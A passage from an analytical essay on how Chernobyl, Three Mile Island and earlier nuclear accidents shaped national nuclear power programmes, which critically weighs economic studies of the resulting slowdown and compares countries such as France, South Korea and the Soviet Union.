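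The moratorium probably stopped little that anyone was about to build. The main planned reactor, at Kaiseraugst near Basel, had faced opposition since protesters occupied the site in 1975. Its backers gave up in 1988, two years before the vote, and the investors received 350 million Swiss francs in compensation. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Switzerland* attributes the cancellation to opposition that followed Chernobyl, but local opposition had already stalled the project for more than a decade before the accident led to its cancellation. The accident also produced a national majority for a cause that voters had rejected twice.

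### The Netherlands, Finland and West Germany

Chernobyl interrupted plans for new reactors in the Netherlands and Finland before construction began. The Dutch government had decided in 1985 to build at least two large reactors and was choosing sites. It suspended the plan after the accident, though the country's two existing reactors stayed open. Finnish companies were seeking approval for a fifth reactor in early 1986 and shelved the proposal after the accident. They later tried again, but parliament refused in 1993 by 107 votes to 90. These are fairly clear cases of restraint, because the plans were current and their backers still wanted them. The decisions were also cheap, because there were no half-built plants to write off.

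West Germany changed its policy less, though it had more to lose from abandoning nuclear power. Its utilities had not started building a new reactor since 1982, which AI Impacts attributes to the rising cost of regulation. In June 1986 Chancellor Helmut Kohl created a federal ministry for the environment and nuclear safety, but his government continued to support nuclear power. The Brokdorf reactor near Hamburg opened that October, less than six months after the accident, and by 1989 utilities had opened the three reactors they began building in 1982.

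The larger change was in the opposition Social Democrats, who had supported nuclear power while in government but voted in August 1986 to seek a phase-out within ten years. They had no majority in the national parliament, but they governed North Rhine-Westphalia, where a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar had been essentially complete since 1985. The state government, which already had doubts about the project, withheld the remaining permits, and the federal government abandoned the reactor in March 1991. As at Shoreham, a lower level of government had stopped a finished reactor by blocking its licence. The Kohl government also closed East Germany's Soviet-designed reactors around the time of unification in 1990, because bringing them up to western standards would have been too expensive.

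### Żarnowiec and Bataan

In Poland and the Philippines the accident coincided with a change of regime. In 1982 Poland's communist government began building a plant with four Soviet-designed reactors at Żarnowiec, near the Baltic coast. Chernobyl created opposition to the plant, and protests grew, but the opponents had little power until communist rule ended, and construction continued. In May 1990 they won a referendum, with 86 percent voting against the plant. Only the Gdańsk region took part, although Prokip (2020), in *Anniversary of Chernobyl Finds European Nuclear Power at a Crossroad*, describes it as a vote by the nation's citizens. Turnout was too low to make the result binding, but the new government abandoned the project that September. It also had economic reasons to stop, since it was short of money and the collapse of heavy industry was reducing the demand for electricity.

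The Philippine dictator Ferdinand Marcos had bought a 620-megawatt reactor from Westinghouse, and construction began in 1976 at Bataan, west of Manila. Marcos suspended the work after Three Mile Island for a safety inquiry, then let it resume. By early 1986 the plant was essentially complete, at a cost of about $2 billion. Critics worried about earthquakes, a nearby volcano, and the commissions Westinghouse had paid to a friend of Marcos. Mass protests drove Marcos from power that February, and Corazon Aquino became president. Within days of the Chernobyl accident, her government announced that it would not run the plant. It already had good reasons to distrust the project, so the accident may have affected the timing of that decision more than the decision itself. The reactor has never operated, and the Philippine government was still repaying the debt two decades later.

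### Decisions made before the accident

Some countries often listed as rejecting nuclear power after Chernobyl had decided earlier. Austrians had voted in 1978 not to open the Zwentendorf nuclear plant. Some politicians and business leaders still hoped to reverse the result, but the accident ended those hopes. Denmark had no power reactors, and its parliament had removed nuclear power from its energy plans in March 1985. Spain's Socialist government had stopped work on five reactors under a moratorium in 1984, when the utilities were deep in debt and the country had more generating capacity than it needed.

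Sweden committed in 1980 to closing all its reactors by 2010. After Chernobyl, parliament decided that the first two would close in 1995 and 1996, but it dropped those dates in 1991 because of concern about jobs and electricity prices. The accident made the 1980 decision harder to reverse, at least for a time, but treating the phase-out as a response to Chernobyl would exaggerate the accident's effect.

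### The Soviet Union

The Soviet authorities at first tried to keep the accident secret. They waited about 36 hours before evacuating Pripyat, a city of some 49,000 people two miles from the plant. On 28 April radiation sensors at a Swedish nuclear plant picked up the fallout, and Moscow issued a brief announcement that evening. The delay harmed children, whose high thyroid doses UNSCEAR links to contaminated milk and the lack of prompt measures against it.

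For the next two years, the government showed little sign of retreating from nuclear power. It restarted Chernobyl's three surviving reactors, two of them before the end of 1986. According to Prokip, six new reactors entered service in Ukraine between 1986 and 1990. Residents could not demand a licensing hearing or sue the builder, and the plants did not need private lenders.

Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness, or glasnost, then made public protest possible. Environmental campaigns were among the first the authorities tolerated, and in several republics they became a way to object to rule from Moscow. In September 1988 thousands of Lithuanians formed a ring around the Ignalina plant, and the government abandoned a third reactor there. Between 1987 and 1991 it also cancelled or suspended plants near Minsk, Odessa, Krasnodar and Gorky, and in Crimea and Tatarstan. Prokip dates Russia's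 halt in building from 1987 to 2000, though crews finished several reactors already under construction.

Protest does not account for all of these decisions, because money was also running out. But the order of events suggests that protest mattered, since the programme continued after Chernobyl while the state could ignore the public, and cancellations became common when it no longer could.

Ukraine's parliament voted in 1990 for a five-year moratorium on new nuclear capacity but cancelled it in 1993. By then Ukraine was independent, its economy was collapsing, and it was struggling to pay Russia for oil and gas. Three more reactors later entered service, and Chernobyl's last working reactor ran until 2000.

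Armenia went further and closed its only nuclear plant, two reactors at Metsamor, in early 1989. Protesters had campaigned against the plant since Chernobyl, but the immediate cause was an earthquake in December 1988 that killed about 25,000 people but did not damage the plant. Within a few years, Azerbaijan and Turkey had closed their borders with Armenia during the war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Fuel deliveries became unreliable, and for several winters people had electricity for only an hour or two a day. The government restarted one reactor in 1995. In both countries, public fear of reactors had been strong enough to win a political decision, but governments reversed it when they faced a severe energy shortage.

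### Conventions and repairs

Governments agreed on an international response before most of them had settled their own policies, and that response did not limit reactor construction. In September 1986, five months after the accident, members of the IAEA adopted two conventions. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to tell others quickly, directly or through the IAEA, about an accident whose fallout may cross its borders and endanger people elsewhere. The country must report the time, the place and what it knows about the release. The duty covers reactors of every kind, including military ones, but reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary.

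The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency lets a country ask others for experts and equipment. The others must reply promptly but do not have to help. Both conventions dealt with obvious failures in April 1986, but neither set safety standards for reactors or gave inspectors the power to close one.

In 1989 reactor operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which sends teams to review its members' plants. It did for the rest of the world roughly what INPO had been doing in the United States since 1980. The IAEA's advisers introduced the term "safety culture" for the habits and attitudes they had found missing in the Soviet industry.

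Soviet engineers also modified the remaining RBMKs. They installed up to 90 additional neutron absorbers in each core and used more highly enriched uranium, which together weakened the effect of steam on the chain reaction. They redesigned the control rods and made emergency shutdown faster. They also added a control-room display showing how much control the rods still had, and required two keys to bypass the emergency protection system. The United States shut down a graphite reactor that made plutonium for weapons at Hanford, Washington, but the Soviet Union kept most of its RBMKs in service. Hinderstein counts seven still operating in 2026, all in Russia.

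## How much of the slowdown the accidents caused

After 1986 the number of working reactors in the world's democracies grew much more slowly. Economists disagree about how much of the slowdown the accidents caused. Poberejsky and Gex estimate that the United States would have about 200 more reactors without the Three Mile Island accident. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, estimate that it would have 173 more without Chernobyl. These are largely the same missing reactors, so adding the two figures would count most of them twice. The record of American orders suggests that both figures are much too high.

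### The drop after 1986

Makarin and colleagues studied 34 countries with nuclear power programmes. They counted 15 of them as democracies, because these scored at least 8 out of 10 on a standard index in 1985. The 15 had 294 of the world's 363 reactors that year. For each country, the study compares the yearly change in the number of operating reactors before and after Chernobyl:

Yearly change in reactors = a constant for each country + β × P + controls

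P is 0 before the accident and 1 after it, so β measures how much growth changed.

| Controls | β in 15 democracies | β in 19 other countries |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.70 | 0.01 |
| Income per person | −1.19 | −0.28 |
| Each country's own trend | −1.01 | −0.30 |

In the simplest version of the analysis, the 15 democracies each added an average of 0.70 fewer reactors a year after 1986, or about ten fewer a year in total, while the other countries did not slow down. Controlling for income makes the drop larger, because richer countries tend to build more reactors and incomes kept rising, so faster growth would be expected after 1986. With that adjustment, the other countries slowed down too, but much less than the democracies.

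Chernobyl happened in the same year for every country, so the equation has no unaffected group for comparison. β therefore includes the effects of everything else that differed between the two periods, such as cheaper oil, spare generating capacity and the after-effects of Three Mile Island. The near-zero result for the other countries also averages the collapse of the Soviet programme with the growth of new ones in South Korea and China.

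Makarin's *Working Papers and Selected Work in Progress* lists the study as a working paper with a major revision coming.

### The lag between orders and openings

A larger problem is that the number of operating reactors reflects decisions that utilities made about ten years earlier. Figures from the Energy Information Administration show American reactors moving through each stage:

| Years | Reactors ordered | Construction permits | Full-power licences | Reactors licensed to operate at end of period |
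|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1974 | 129 | 49 | 38 | 55 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 46 | 17 | 70 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 78 |
| 1983–1986 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 101 |
| 1987–1990 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 112 |
| 1991–1994 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 109 |

American reactor orders collapsed after 1974 and permits after 1978, but the fleet kept growing until 1990 as utilities finished the reactors they had already started. It grew from 96 reactors at the end of 1985 to 112 five years later. This contradicts Makarin and colleagues, who write that the American fleet stopped growing after Chernobyl. It also contradicts the stronger claim in *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a Marginal Revolution blog post about their paper, that the accident ended reactor construction in the United States.

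By the same figures, Chernobyl can have stopped at most 12 of the American reactors then on order. At the end of 1985 utilities had 35 reactors on order that were not yet licensed for full power. Of these, 23 later received licences, utilities cancelled nine, and three stood unfinished. Owners had already given up work on some of those last 12 before the accident. The rest of the 173 would have had to come from new orders, and no utility had placed one for eight years. A reactor ordered in the summer of 1986 would probably not have opened before the mid-1990s, so the American count would have levelled off around 1990 even without Chernobyl.

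An accident can affect openings sooner if it delays plants that are nearly finished. An earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), attributes the drop to longer construction delays in democracies. Seabrook, which Massachusetts held up after Chernobyl, fits that account. But 21 of the 35 American reactors had their licences by the end of 1990, and a delay lowers the count only until the plant opens.

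Other democracies also had reasons to slow down before Chernobyl. By the mid-1980s, France got around two-thirds of its electricity from reactors and sometimes had to run them below capacity. Sweden had already finished the last of the twelve reactors its parliament allowed. France, Sweden and the United States together had about half of the democracies' reactors.

### What construction starts show

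Construction starts respond to events much faster than openings do. In *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, Csereklyei (2013) analysed how much capacity 31 countries began building each year from 1965 to 2009, controlling for energy consumption and how much each country had started building the year before. Worldwide, starts were already falling markedly from 1977. Three Mile Island had no detectable effect outside the United States, but Chernobyl reduced starts worldwide, even after adjusting for the general downward trend.

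The size of that reduction is hard to state. Csereklyei finds a coefficient of −0.82 on the logarithm of capacity started, and reads it as meaning that countries would have started 82 percent more capacity without Chernobyl, but a coefficient on a logarithm is not the same as a percentage. With a time trend included, the coefficient is −0.54. Most countries started nothing in most years, so Csereklyei added one megawatt to every figure before taking logarithms. On this scale, going from no reactor to one of 1,000 megawatts adds 6.9, while going from one such reactor to two adds 0.7. A coefficient of −0.54 is therefore roughly equivalent to one country in 13 starting nothing each year instead of a single large reactor. For 31 countries, that comes to two or three reactors a year, or perhaps four including the carry-over from each year to the next. This estimate is crude, but it is well below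 the ten a year that Makarin and colleagues' figures imply.

Even this smaller effect may be exaggerated. For every country, Csereklyei tried 30,504 combinations of how long each accident might matter and kept the one that fit best, rather than setting the durations in advance. This makes it easier to find an effect where there is none. Csereklyei acknowledges that some of the results are implausible. For instance, a 1969 accident at Lucens, a small Swiss reactor, appears to have held back construction in China for decades.

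For the United States, Csereklyei finds a very large effect from Three Mile Island and none from Chernobyl. The Chernobyl result agrees with the record of reactor orders. The Three Mile Island result is less informative, because American construction starts had almost ended by 1979 for several reasons, and a variable that switches on in that year picks up the effects of all of them. The data also leave out almost every plant that utilities abandoned during construction after the accident, where its effect should be clearest. Interest rates and inflation made no measurable difference in this model, but a single year's figures are a poor guide to whether a utility could finance a ten-year project. Csereklyei also reports that Fuhrmann (2012), using a different statistical model, found that both accidents reduced construction.

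### America without Three Mile Island

Poberejsky and Gex focus on Three Mile Island. They use a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries whose combined reactor building resembled America's before the accident. They assume that without the accident, the United States would have kept pace with this mix, which gives their estimate of 200 additional reactors.

The method implausibly assumes that only the accident set the United States apart from the other countries after 1979. American reactor orders had already collapsed, and France, which built many reactors in the 1980s, had a state-owned utility. Of the American reactors on order at the end of 1978, 74 never opened. Even if the accident had stopped all 74, the other 126 missing reactors would have required new orders when utilities had far more capacity than they needed.

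Poberejsky and Gex have more persuasive evidence on reactors already under construction. Of the 94 such reactors in 1979, utilities finished 52 and cancelled 42. Koomey and Hultman point out that 40 percent of all cancellations came before the accident. Poberejsky and Gex reply that three-quarters of the cancellations during construction, which were the expensive ones, came between 1979 and 1984. But interest rates peaked in the same years, so timing alone is not enough to separate the effect of the accident from the effect of high interest rates.

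In the scenario, reactors would now supply 94 percent of American electricity instead of 18 percent. The figure also assumes that each reactor would be about three times as powerful. Poberejsky and Gex infer that lost research kept reactors small, because patents in one branch of nuclear physics fell from about 250 a year before the accident to about 30 in 1980. But that branch covers energy and radiation from radioactive sources. Reactors and nuclear power plants have their own patent categories, and patents in neither fell as steeply. Tripling today's average would also mean reactors of about 3,000 megawatts, twice the size of the largest in the late 1970s. With 200 more reactors of the present size, nuclear power would supply a little under 60 percent of American electricity.

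### Fallout and Swedish voters

None of these studies can observe a world without the accident, but *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) makes a cleaner comparison within Sweden. Nearly all the fallout came down with rain, so some of the country's 284 municipalities received a great deal and others almost none. Aircraft measured the caesium on the ground within weeks. If rainfall on those few days was unrelated to local politics, any later difference between wet and dry municipalities is probably due to the fallout.

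The Swedish Greens, who opposed nuclear power, rose from 1.5 percent of the national vote in 1985 to 5.5 percent in 1988 and entered parliament for the first time. Their vote rose more in municipalities that received more fallout from Chernobyl. Annual surveys show that support for nuclear power was also lower there just after the accident, especially among people who often read local newspapers. People there worried mainly about cancer and damage to their surroundings, and less about another reactor accident. The gap in attitudes began to fade in the late 1980s.

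Chance may have helped the Greens in Härnösand, a heavily affected town where one of their leaders lived and took radiation readings with her own Geiger counter. The deaths of thousands of seals off the west coast in 1988, which people at first blamed on pollution, may also have helped the party, but they would not explain why it did better where more caesium fell.

Mehic's method measures only the additional effect of living with fallout. It does not show how much the news of Chernobyl changed views in dry areas of Sweden. In a survey that Makarin and colleagues cite, the share of Finns with a positive view of nuclear power fell from 35 to 22 percent after the accident. But changes in opinion did not lead directly to changes in policy. The established Swedish parties kept their positions, partly because reactors supplied about half the country's electricity and the Social Democrats had close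 ties to steel and paper unions.

### Coal, oil and Congress

Makarin and colleagues propose that fossil-fuel interests turned public fear into policy. Reactors competed with coal, oil and gas, so an accident gave these industries a motive and an opportunity to act. They look for evidence in American campaign donations and newspapers, and in the British parliament.

It tracks 381 fossil-fuel companies that gave money to political campaigns between 1979 and 2014. Their donations rose by about 40 percent relative to other companies' in the 1986 election cycle and remained higher for about a decade. These estimates are only weakly statistically significant. The 1986 increase came from more companies giving, as existing donors did not give detectably more. The oil industry also had another reason to seek support in Congress that year, because the price of oil had just collapsed.

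The voting records are more suggestive. Before Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more fossil-fuel money did not vote against nuclear power more often, though they were more likely to miss the vote. Afterwards, a given member tended to vote against it more often when those donations were higher. The change was concentrated in close votes. On 37 bills that directly affected nuclear investment, recipients leaned in favour of nuclear power before the accident but not afterwards. However, companies may have given more to members who were already turning against nuclear power.

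To study newspaper coverage, the paper uses ChatGPT to classify articles from the three largest dailies in each state, covering about six months before and after Chernobyl. Fossil-fuel companies did not buy more advertising after the accident. But newspapers that already relied more on fossil-fuel advertising published more articles critical of nuclear power, with about a fifth more articles for each doubling of that advertising's share. Editors may have wanted to please advertisers. They may also have been writing for readers in coal and oil regions, who had their own reasons to dislike reactors.

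In Britain the link between the coal industry and politicians was public, because miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament. Chernobyl came a year after the miners had lost a long strike against Margaret Thatcher's government, which saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on them. After the accident, members sponsored by the miners' unions made many more anti-nuclear speeches than their colleagues. A general concern for safety is unlikely to explain this, because they did not talk more about hospitals, health or clean air, and members sponsored by other unions did not become more vocal against nuclear power. The increase began in 1987, as an election approached, rather than straight after the accident.

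This is good evidence that some fossil-fuel interests tried to exploit Chernobyl, but it does not connect their efforts to any cancelled reactor. The British parliament rarely voted on nuclear questions, and by 1986 American utilities had almost no reactors left to cancel. Qian's earlier version also reports a sharper slowdown in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. Lobbying could explain that, but so could cheap domestic coal or gas, which makes a reactor a worse investment.

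### The price of restraint

A reactor that never opens may leave a coal plant running, and soot from coal shortens lives. Using satellite data from 2001 to 2020, Makarin and colleagues find that particles in the air over the nearest city fall by nearly a fifth when a nuclear plant opens, leaving out China, where the fall is larger. From this they estimate that an average plant saves 816,058 years of life. They then multiply:

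Reactors lost = 0.301 per country per year × 34 countries × 38 years ≈ 389

Life-years lost = 389 × 816,058 ≈ 318 million

Of these, they assign 141 million to the United States and 33 million to the United Kingdom. They warn that the estimates "should not be interpreted literally", because the pollution data begin long after the accident and because a reactor may now displace more or less fossil fuel than it did in the 1980s.

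There are two other reasons for caution: the calculation assumes that reactor building would have continued at its earlier pace for 38 years, and it multiplies a benefit per plant by a number of reactors, though many plants have several. Poberejsky and Gex count 93 reactors at 54 plants in the United States, or about 1.7 per plant. Dividing by that ratio would cut the world total to about 185 million.

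Poberejsky and Gex estimate that Three Mile Island led to 2.3 million premature deaths, 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and $8 trillion to $14 trillion in health costs between 1979 and 2020. In their scenario, nuclear power replaces all American coal by 2002 and all gas by 2010. If each premature death means about ten lost years of life, their total is about 23 million life-years. That is a sixth of Makarin and colleagues' figure for the United States, even though Poberejsky and Gex assume a far larger nuclear industry. The benefit per plant in the 318 million figure is therefore probably much too high.

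A narrower calculation counts only the 42 reactors that utilities cancelled during construction. They could have supplied about 8 percent of American electricity, roughly a tenth of what Poberejsky and Gex's scenario adds, and a tenth of that scenario's death toll is about 230,000. Only some of the cancellations were due to the accident, and low demand would have left some of the plants partly idle. But even a quarter of those 230,000 deaths would exceed Gronlund's projection of 27,000 cancer deaths worldwide from Chernobyl.

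The slowdown may also have prevented accidents at reactors that were never built. Makarin and colleagues could not estimate this benefit because meltdowns are so rare, so they draw no conclusion about whether restraint did more harm than good overall. But they point out that utilities kept old reactors running longer when they built no new ones. After Chernobyl, the average age of reactors in democracies rose by nearly four years relative to other countries, and older designs have more accidents.

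### Dividing up the slowdown

The causes interacted, so the slowdown cannot be divided neatly among them. For example, a new safety rule might ruin a project only because its owner was already short of cash. The evidence still puts some limits on the accidents' share, and these are tightest for the United States.

Weak demand and high borrowing costs account for most of the collapse in orders between 1974 and 1978, and they continued to cause cancellations afterwards. Since 43 percent of all cancellations came before 1979, the accidents could have caused at most the other 57 percent, or 71 reactors.

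The true share is probably much lower. Regulation was a factor in 38 of the 100 cancellations in the government's 1983 study. If the same proportion applied to the 71 later cancellations, regulation would have contributed to about 27 of them, a little over a fifth of the total. This is a rough guide to Three Mile Island's influence, because some of those rules would have come anyway, and the figure leaves out the harm the accident did by alarming investors and giving counties a way to block licences. The accident may also have discouraged later orders, but utilities had spare capacity and cheaper alternatives, so it probably did not prevent many before the 1990s.

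Regulation is hard to treat as a separate cause, because it grew before the accidents and then became one of the main ways they raised costs. Sonja Schmid, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, calls it the industry's "scapegoat" in Straight Arrow News' *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again* (2026). But costs rose steeply between nearly identical reactors at the same company, which suggests that regulation was more than a scapegoat. Politics also affected costs. Benson found that nuclear plants, unlike coal plants, cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, which suggests that local opposition caused some of the costs that look purely economic.

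The case for counting lobbying as a separate cause of the slowdown is the weakest. Lobbying may have prolonged Chernobyl's effect in Congress and the press, but nobody has shown how many reactors it stopped, and in the United States it intensified after the main collapse.

Outside the United States, Chernobyl mattered more than Three Mile Island, but how much it contributed to the slowdown varied greatly by country. Scientific American describes it as just one factor in nuclear power's troubles, which is right for the world as a whole, but it was probably decisive in Italy, the Netherlands and Finland. Those countries dropped plans for only a few reactors, so their decisions account for only a small part of the worldwide slowdown.

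## Programmes that carried on after accidents

Italy closed its reactors after Chernobyl, but France ended the 1980s with 55 reactors in commercial operation, up from 15 at the start of the decade. Armed forces also kept using reactors and nuclear weapons after accidents, at least two of which did more damage to the surrounding area than Three Mile Island. These programmes relied on much the same physics as those that slowed or stopped, so the difference is more likely to lie in who owned them, who could stop them and what their owners would have lost by stopping.

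### France

France turned to nuclear power after the oil embargo of 1973. It had little fuel of its own, and the IAEA's *France tables* show that it relied on other countries for 76 percent of its energy that year. In March 1974 Pierre Messmer's government decided to speed up reactor building. Électricité de France (EDF), the state utility, ordered 16 reactors that year, according to Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* (2025). Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from 8 percent in 1973 to 75 percent in 1990.

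EDF avoided many of the problems that American utilities had. It ordered reactors in batches of a single design, saved most improvements for the next batch, and usually finished a reactor in about six years. It settled safety standards in private talks with the state's atomic energy agency and other government experts. Towns that accepted a reactor collected large local taxes from it. Residents of Golfech, in the south-west, voted heavily against a plant in 1975. In 1982 EDF agreed to pay the region 10 million francs a year during construction and 6 million a year afterwards, and work began that year.

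French opponents of nuclear power had public support in the 1970s but few ways to use it. Works in Progress calls the French anti-nuclear movement one of the weakest in the world, but this was not true in that decade. The share of French people in favour of nuclear power fell from 74 percent in 1974 to 47 percent in 1978, according to *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries* (Delmas and Heiman, 2001). In July 1977 one person died and about 100 were injured in a protest against Superphénix, a fast breeder reactor at Creys-Malville.

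Delmas and Heiman explain this with a simple model that places policies on a line from pro-nuclear to anti-nuclear. In the United States, the regulator proposes a policy, Congress pulls it back if it falls outside the range Congress will tolerate, and the courts can then move it within that range. Before about 1971, the range lay at the pro-nuclear end. Public opinion then moved it towards the other end, and disagreements within Congress widened it, which gave the courts more room to side with opponents. In France, the president and ministries chose the policy, party discipline secured parliament's support, and the courts had almost no role. The same protests could therefore change policy in the United States but not in France.

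Their result contradicts a common view in economics that divided government and independent courts make a country's promises to investors more believable. American utilities had to trust state commissions as well as the federal government. Louisiana's commission, for example, ruled that Gulf States Utilities had been imprudent when it resumed building its River Bend reactor in February 1979, and the company stood to lose $1.4 billion. EDF faced no comparable commission. But the model leaves out demand and interest rates, and Delmas and Heiman built it after they knew the outcome in both countries. They also date the American decline to 1971, two years before orders peaked.

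*The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (Koopmans and Duyvendak, 1995) supports the main point with evidence from more countries. It compares each country's plans with what it built and with opinion polls. In the last two columns, a positive number means that more people found the risks unacceptable than thought nuclear power worthwhile.

| Country | Nuclear share of electricity planned in 1974 | Actual share in 1988 | Opponents' lead in 1978 (points) | Opponents' lead in 1987 (points) |
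|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 50% | 66% | 12 | 6 |
| France | 68% | 70% | 2 | −3 |
| Switzerland | 44% | 37% | −2 | 10 |
| West Germany | 47% | 34% | 11 | 19 |
| United Kingdom | 43% | 19% | −32 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 43% | 5% | 26 | 27 |
| Italy | 43% | 0% | −24 | 46 |
| Denmark | 23% | 0% | −3 | 49 |

The Swiss opinion figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990. If public opinion had decided policy, Italy should have built more than France, because Italians were much more favourable in 1978. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that policy mostly shaped opinion instead, and that people stopped seeing reactors as a problem where they had no chance of blocking them. Eight countries are too few to prove this, and Chernobyl must explain part of the jump in Italian opposition. Britain also fits the argument poorly, because its delays came more from trouble inside the industry than from protest.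 But *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, another comparative study, also finds that neither critical opinion nor large protests are enough to change policy.

French people did not trust their government more than people elsewhere trusted theirs. After Three Mile Island, more than 75 percent of those polled thought a similar accident could happen in France and that the public would not be told the truth about it. Even so, 45 percent wanted the programme to continue and 37 percent did not. Dorothy Nelkin of Cornell University reports the poll in Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* and observes that few people expected to influence the decision.

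The French response to Chernobyl was similar. Multinational Monitor (1986) quoted a prediction, made within weeks of the accident, that it "won't have any effect" on French acceptance of nuclear power. In the German town of Kehl, on the Rhine, children were told not to play on the grass and people left lettuces uneaten. Across the bridge in Strasbourg, the authorities declared similar lettuces harmless. The West German government also said there was no acute danger, but state and local governments contradicted it by banning fresh vegetables and closing playgrounds. No French authority was both independent enough and willing to do the same.

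France did slow down, however. EDF started building only two reactors between Chernobyl and 2007, both at Civaux in western France, mainly because it had already built too many. Messmer's planners had overestimated demand, just as American utilities had. The government limited new projects to about one a year from 1984, two years before Chernobyl, and froze orders in 1991. The slowdown therefore involved little restraint. Because EDF finished its reactors quickly, the bad forecast left it with surplus electricity to export instead of half-built plants.

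French reactors were not completely safe from politics either. Delmas and Heiman count only two cancellations, both of a design that EDF had decided to stop using. Their count leaves out a plant planned at Plogoff, in Brittany, which had met violent local protests and which François Mitterrand dropped after winning the presidency in 1981. In 1997 a new government that included the Greens decided to close the Superphénix reactor. Opponents in France could win when an election brought an ally to power, but rarely in court or at a licensing hearing.

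### South Korea

South Korea also had a state utility and hardly any fuel. The Korea Electric Power Company was the country's only electricity company from 1961 to 2001, and the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in South Korea* says that the country still imports 98 percent of its fossil fuel. Construction records in the IAEA's *Republic of Korea* profile give these totals:

| Years | Reactors started | Reactors entering commercial operation |
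|---|---|---|
| 1972–1979 | 4 | 1 |
| 1980–1985 | 5 | 3 |
| 1986–1989 | 1 | 5 |
| 1990–1999 | 9 | 7 |
| 2000–2009 | 7 | 4 |

The fourth reactor at the Kori plant entered commercial operation on 29 April 1986, three days after the explosion at Chernobyl, and the company finished the other four then under construction by 1989. It began building no new reactors between July 1983 and December 1989, but that gap began nearly three years before the accident. The company then resumed building at a faster rate.

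Valentine and Sovacool (2010) studied how nuclear power began in Japan and South Korea and identified six conditions that helped it expand. The state guided the economy, planned energy centrally, relied on technical experts and presented new technology as a route to national revival. It also suppressed challenges to its authority, and few citizens were politically active. The last two conditions describe South Korea under military-backed rule. Dictatorship may have helped the programme begin there, but the programme did not need it to continue. Mass protests forced free presidential elections in 1987, and South Korea began building 17 reactors over the next 22 years.

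Democracy gave opponents in South Korea some power. In 1990 residents of Anmyeon island rioted over a secret plan to store nuclear waste there, and the government withdrew it. Reactor projects fared better than waste stores, probably because the country needed the electricity. Consumption more than doubled between 2000 and 2018, so the utility had customers for each new plant, unlike American utilities in the late 1970s. Reactors also stayed relatively cheap. *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* (Liu, 2025) reports that costs in China and South Korea appear to have stabilised once more than 75 percent of a reactor's content was made domestically.

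### Windscale and Kyshtym

Two of the worst nuclear accidents before Chernobyl happened eleven days apart in the autumn of 1957, at plants that made plutonium for bombs. One was at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, where Britain had two reactors called piles. Fans cooled their graphite cores by blowing air through them and out of tall chimneys. Neutrons knock atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy that can later escape as a burst of heat. To release this energy safely, the operators warmed the core gently from time to time. In October they heated the first pile a second time because the release seemed to be dying away. Their instruments did not measure the hottest part of the core, and on 10 October they found that fuel was burning.

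The next day they put the fire out with water, which risked an explosion. The usual early estimate is that about 20,000 curies of iodine-131 escaped, at least a thousand times as much as at Three Mile Island. The authorities banned milk from an area that grew to about 200 square miles, and farmers poured it away for several weeks.

An inquiry under the physicist William Penney found faults in instruments, instructions and organisation. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan published a shorter account and withheld the full report, which came out only in 1988, so the public knew about the fire but not how it had happened. Macmillan was trying to persuade the United States to share its nuclear weapons secrets again, and feared that the report would help opponents in Congress. Congress changed the law to allow this sharing in 1958.

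Neither pile ran again, although the second was undamaged. The reactors next door at Calder Hall were already making plutonium as well as electricity, and four more opened at Chapelcross in Scotland from 1959. Britain tested its first successful hydrogen bomb four weeks after the fire. The government reorganised safety at its atomic sites and in 1959 created an inspectorate to license civil reactors. Windscale is a case of safety reform, because the government gave up a dangerous type of reactor but kept the plutonium programme.

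The other accident took place on 29 September at Mayak, a secret complex in the Urals. Cooling failed in a tank of highly radioactive liquid waste, which dried out and exploded. The blast released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most of it fell close to the tank, but about a tenth drifted over a strip some 300 kilometres long. The Soviet authorities moved roughly 10,000 people out of their villages over nearly two years without telling them why. A regional newspaper attributed the glow in the sky to the northern lights. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because the city that housed Mayak's workers did not appear on maps.

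People outside the Soviet Union heard little about the Mayak accident until 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described it in *New Scientist*. The head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The Soviet government confirmed it in 1989. Mayak had gone on making plutonium throughout, although its managers changed how they stored waste.

Koopmans and Duyvendak argue that even Chernobyl would probably have caused little political turmoil before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, because the press would have kept silent. That may be true inside the Soviet Union, but Swedish instruments would still have detected the fallout. The Kyshtym accident was easier to keep secret because little of the contamination crossed a border.

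### Reactors at sea

Naval reactors are the closest test of whether ownership mattered, because most civil reactors in America descended from them. The submarine *Thresher* sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, which disabled electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The submarine then lacked the power to drive itself upwards, and ice probably blocked the air lines for emptying its ballast tanks. Some specialists who studied the sound recordings think an electrical fault came first.

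Inspectors had earlier checked 145 of *Thresher*'s brazed pipe joints and found 14 percent below standard. The submarine had about 3,000 such joints, so at that rate more than 400 would have been substandard.

The Navy restricted how deep its submarines could dive, and within two months it set up a programme called SUBSAFE. SUBSAFE required shipyards to test every part that kept the sea out, keep records tracing each part's materials and workmanship, and prove that the submarine could recover from flooding. A submarine could not return to its full depth until the Navy had certified it. The Navy also changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. Since then it has lost one, *Scorpion* in 1968, which it had not yet certified under SUBSAFE.

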